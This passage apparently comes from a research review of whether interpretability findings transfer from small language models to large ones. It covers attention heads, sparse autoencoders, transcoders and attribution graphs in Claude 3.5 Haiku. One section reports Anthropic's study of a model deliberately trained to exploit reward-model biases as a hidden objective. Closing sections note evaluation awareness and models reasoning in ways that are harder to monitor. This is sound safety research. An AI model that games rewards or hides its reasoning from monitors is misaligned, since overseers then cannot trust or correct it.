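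Lieberum and colleagues found that "content gatherer" heads attend to the text of the right answer and carry information about it to the final token. The correct-letter heads use this information in their queries to find the matching label. Induction heads had suggested a different hypothesis, in which the model copies each label into the vectors of the answer text that follows it, attends to the text of the right answer, and reads off the label. The researchers rejected this hypothesis because the correct-letter heads attended to the labels instead of the text.

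Merullo and colleagues found content gatherer heads that do a similar job in GPT-2 Medium, which is about 200 times smaller than Chinchilla. A small model can therefore have part of the mechanism without the multiple-choice skill.

### Explaining the correct-letter heads

Where the correct-letter heads attend does not explain what information they use to choose a label, so Lieberum and colleagues compressed the part of the queries and keys that varied between prompts to three dimensions. The heads worked as well as before on ordinary MMLU prompts. Three dimensions are enough to tell four labels apart because four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. The keys formed four clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron.

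One possible explanation was that these dimensions represent an item's position in a list, so that the query would mean "second item" and not "B". In that case, changing the labels should make little difference. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by altering the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result with compressed queries and keys |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | Little change |
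| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | The heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did badly |

For random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as for A to D, but were shorter. The three dimensions therefore seem to represent partly a letter's position in the list and partly the letter itself. Lieberum and colleagues summarised a head's operation in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that the pseudocode would not reliably predict what happens with unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

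Some of the patching results were also hard to explain. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later layers weaken logits that are too strong. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that backup heads like those in GPT-2 small might explain other confusing results. They did not test either idea, so their study does not confirm that the finding about backup heads transfers to Chinchilla.

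### From heads to features

One difficulty with explaining a head or an MLP block is that it may handle many features at once, especially if those features are in superposition. Researchers have therefore moved to smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a vector x from inside a model as a combination of features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), and x′ = W_dec f + b_dec.

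Each number in f is the strength of one feature. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible while penalising active features, so that only a few are active at a time. The toy networks in the last section represented many features in a few dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them again.

Anthropic published sparse autoencoder results for a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, both in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its collection of interpretability research. Both autoencoders produced many interpretable features. Success in a tiny model did predict success in a production model here, although a method transferred rather than a particular circuit.

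The method also has weaknesses. Barez and colleagues list several, including features that differ between random seeds and single concepts that split into several features. Both make it hard to match features between a small model and a large one.

Researchers use transcoders to study how one feature leads to another, which a dictionary of features does not explain. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's *output* from its input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained one with 30 million features to replace all the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the resulting replacement model, a more interpretable copy of Haiku, to build the attribution graphs that showed Claude's two paths for addition.

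The copy is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference from the original model. They also fix the attention patterns to those of the original. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones, remove the weakest contributions and group related features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about Claude, which they test by strengthening or suppressing features in Claude itself.

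Using features may not solve the problems researchers had with larger components. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits of features, like circuits of whole components or neurons, are not both consistent across prompts and specific to one task.

### What the graphs explained in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which shows that the model uses the intermediate fact. He and colleagues did not run this kind of test in their study of two-step questions in small models. The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Claude combines the two-step method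 with a shortcut.

In a second example, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, though the researchers had expected Claude to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, adding features for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

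Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined. They also cite earlier research that found no evidence of planning in small models and tentative signs of it in larger ones. If that difference is real, a researcher who studied only small models would have missed the mechanism.

Few of these results test a prediction from a small model, because the researchers avoided starting with a hypothesis. Some do resemble earlier findings. For example, Lindsey and colleagues compare the features for antonyms to function vectors. They also found features in late layers that lower the probability of a likely next word, much as copy-suppression heads do in Pythia. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

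Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published examples are successes, so they can't be used to judge how often the method works.

Because the method fixes attention patterns, its graph for "Ada Birk opened the door. Ada" could show that information about "Birk" came from the earlier text, but not why a head attended there. That choice is central to how induction heads work, and to how the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla work. The original method is therefore least informative about the kind of circuit that researchers understand best in small models. In July 2025, Anthropic described a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and include them in the graphs.

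The replacement model may also reach the right output by a different route from Claude's. If suppressing a feature in Claude changes its answer as expected, that supports the graph's account of the feature, but it doesn't confirm every step between the feature and the answer. Some interventions also had to be several times stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the graphs captured only part of the mechanism.

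### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues also measured how one property differs between Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model. They took paragraphs in English, French and Chinese versions and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version).

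If the English version activates 600 features and the French version 500, with 300 in common, the overlap is 300/800, or 0.375. The researchers compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, because some features would be active in both by chance.

The overlap in features between languages was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. It was higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. The smaller model's degree of sharing would therefore have been a poor estimate of Haiku's.

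The comparison is direct, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend or to separate the effect of size from other differences between them. The result may also depend on the dictionaries. If the smaller model's dictionary split a concept into English and Chinese features, its measured overlap would be too low. Anthropic describes the result as an increase in shared circuitry, but the overlap measure counts active features, not the connections between them.

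For Haiku alone, there is better evidence that the circuits are shared. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in the three languages. In the groups of features they labelled as multilingual, 20 of 27 features were active in all three prompts. They then suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time, but only when the synonym features were at about four times their usual strength.

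### What fine-tuning does to earlier circuits

A circuit that transfers across model sizes might still disappear during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Claude research suggests that this later training often connects existing features in new ways.

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it invented an answer, pickleball. When they rephrased the prompt as a user's question, Haiku replied that it had no record of this person. The graph for the second prompt still contained features that favoured naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweighed them.

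These "can't answer" features are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. Activating the known-answer features made Haiku name a sport for Batkin. Fine-tuning had therefore left the tendency to guess in place and added a mechanism to hold it back. Lindsey and colleagues say their results corroborate an earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues, which found features for known and unknown entities and showed that they affect whether a model attempts an answer.

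Haiku's refusals of harmful requests follow a similar pattern. Features for specific dangers, such as software backdoors, are mostly active in text like the pretraining data. They feed into more general features for harmful requests, which are mostly active in conversations. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model learns about separate kinds of harm during pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal.

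The most detailed evidence comes from a model that Anthropic trained to have a hidden objective, so that four teams of researchers could try to uncover it. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Anthropic then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit some of the biases. The model also began to exploit others that it had not been taught to exploit.

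Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that was active in pretraining text almost only where the documents or the biases were mentioned. In the finished model, it was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 questions without the conversation format. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability that the model would add a verse about the poem itself, one of the behaviours it had not been trained to perform, from about 48% to 12%.

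Training had also created other routes to the same behaviour. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, most of the support for "chocolate" came from general cooking features rather than the features for reward-model biases. A researcher who followed only the features known from the documents would have missed the stronger route.

These examples are good evidence that features from pretraining can survive and take on new uses. Zhou and colleagues' study of addition also supports this, since the waves that GPT-2 XL used after fine-tuning came from pretraining. But none of the Claude examples traces one circuit before and after the later training, so they don't show whether a known circuit, such as the one for name completion, would survive long reinforcement learning.

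### How much of a large model researchers can understand

Circuit analysis has made progress on large models. The methods used on GPT-2 small needed no major changes to locate components in Chinchilla. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can usually see the overall picture in one of Haiku's graphs within one or two hours, though checking it takes longer. Venkatesh argues that attention design affects how hard circuits are to study more than size does. In April 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that because of recent advances, interpretability might succeed before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

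Researchers have also extended attribution graphs from a large model to smaller ones, the reverse of the usual direction. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe public software that produces these graphs for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. With it, researchers outside Anthropic can look in small models for mechanisms first seen in Claude.

The evidence against relying on these methods is stronger at present. A graph requires hours of work even for a prompt of tens of words, while current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Barez and colleagues warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, which may widen as models grow.

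The gap matters most when researchers find nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because there is a significant chance that their methods would have missed one. But a positive result can be useful even if the graph is incomplete. In the hidden objective case, suppressing the features changed the behaviour.

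### Production models in 2026

Two leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Neel Nanda, whose work on grokking is a leading example of the older approach, explained the decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One example that influenced him was Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

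Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting misbehaviour during training and use.

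One reason is that researchers may become less able to rely on what models write. Lindsey cites Anthropic's system card (the report published with a model's release), which found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings make it more important to inspect a model's internal activity, but they are not evidence about whether any particular circuit is still present.

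A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, illustrates this change. A Jacobian records how much each number in a model's output would change if each number in an earlier vector changed slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to produce one linear map per layer that reads out the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar vectors, fitting a separate Jacobian to each group and learning how much to weight each one. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

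In the Dallas question, such a tool might reveal "Texas" without identifying the heads and MLP blocks that produced it. That could be enough to detect suspicious reasoning, though not to explain the mechanism behind it. The tool also makes transfer from small models less important, since researchers can apply it to the model they are worried about without assuming that model shares a circuit with a smaller one.
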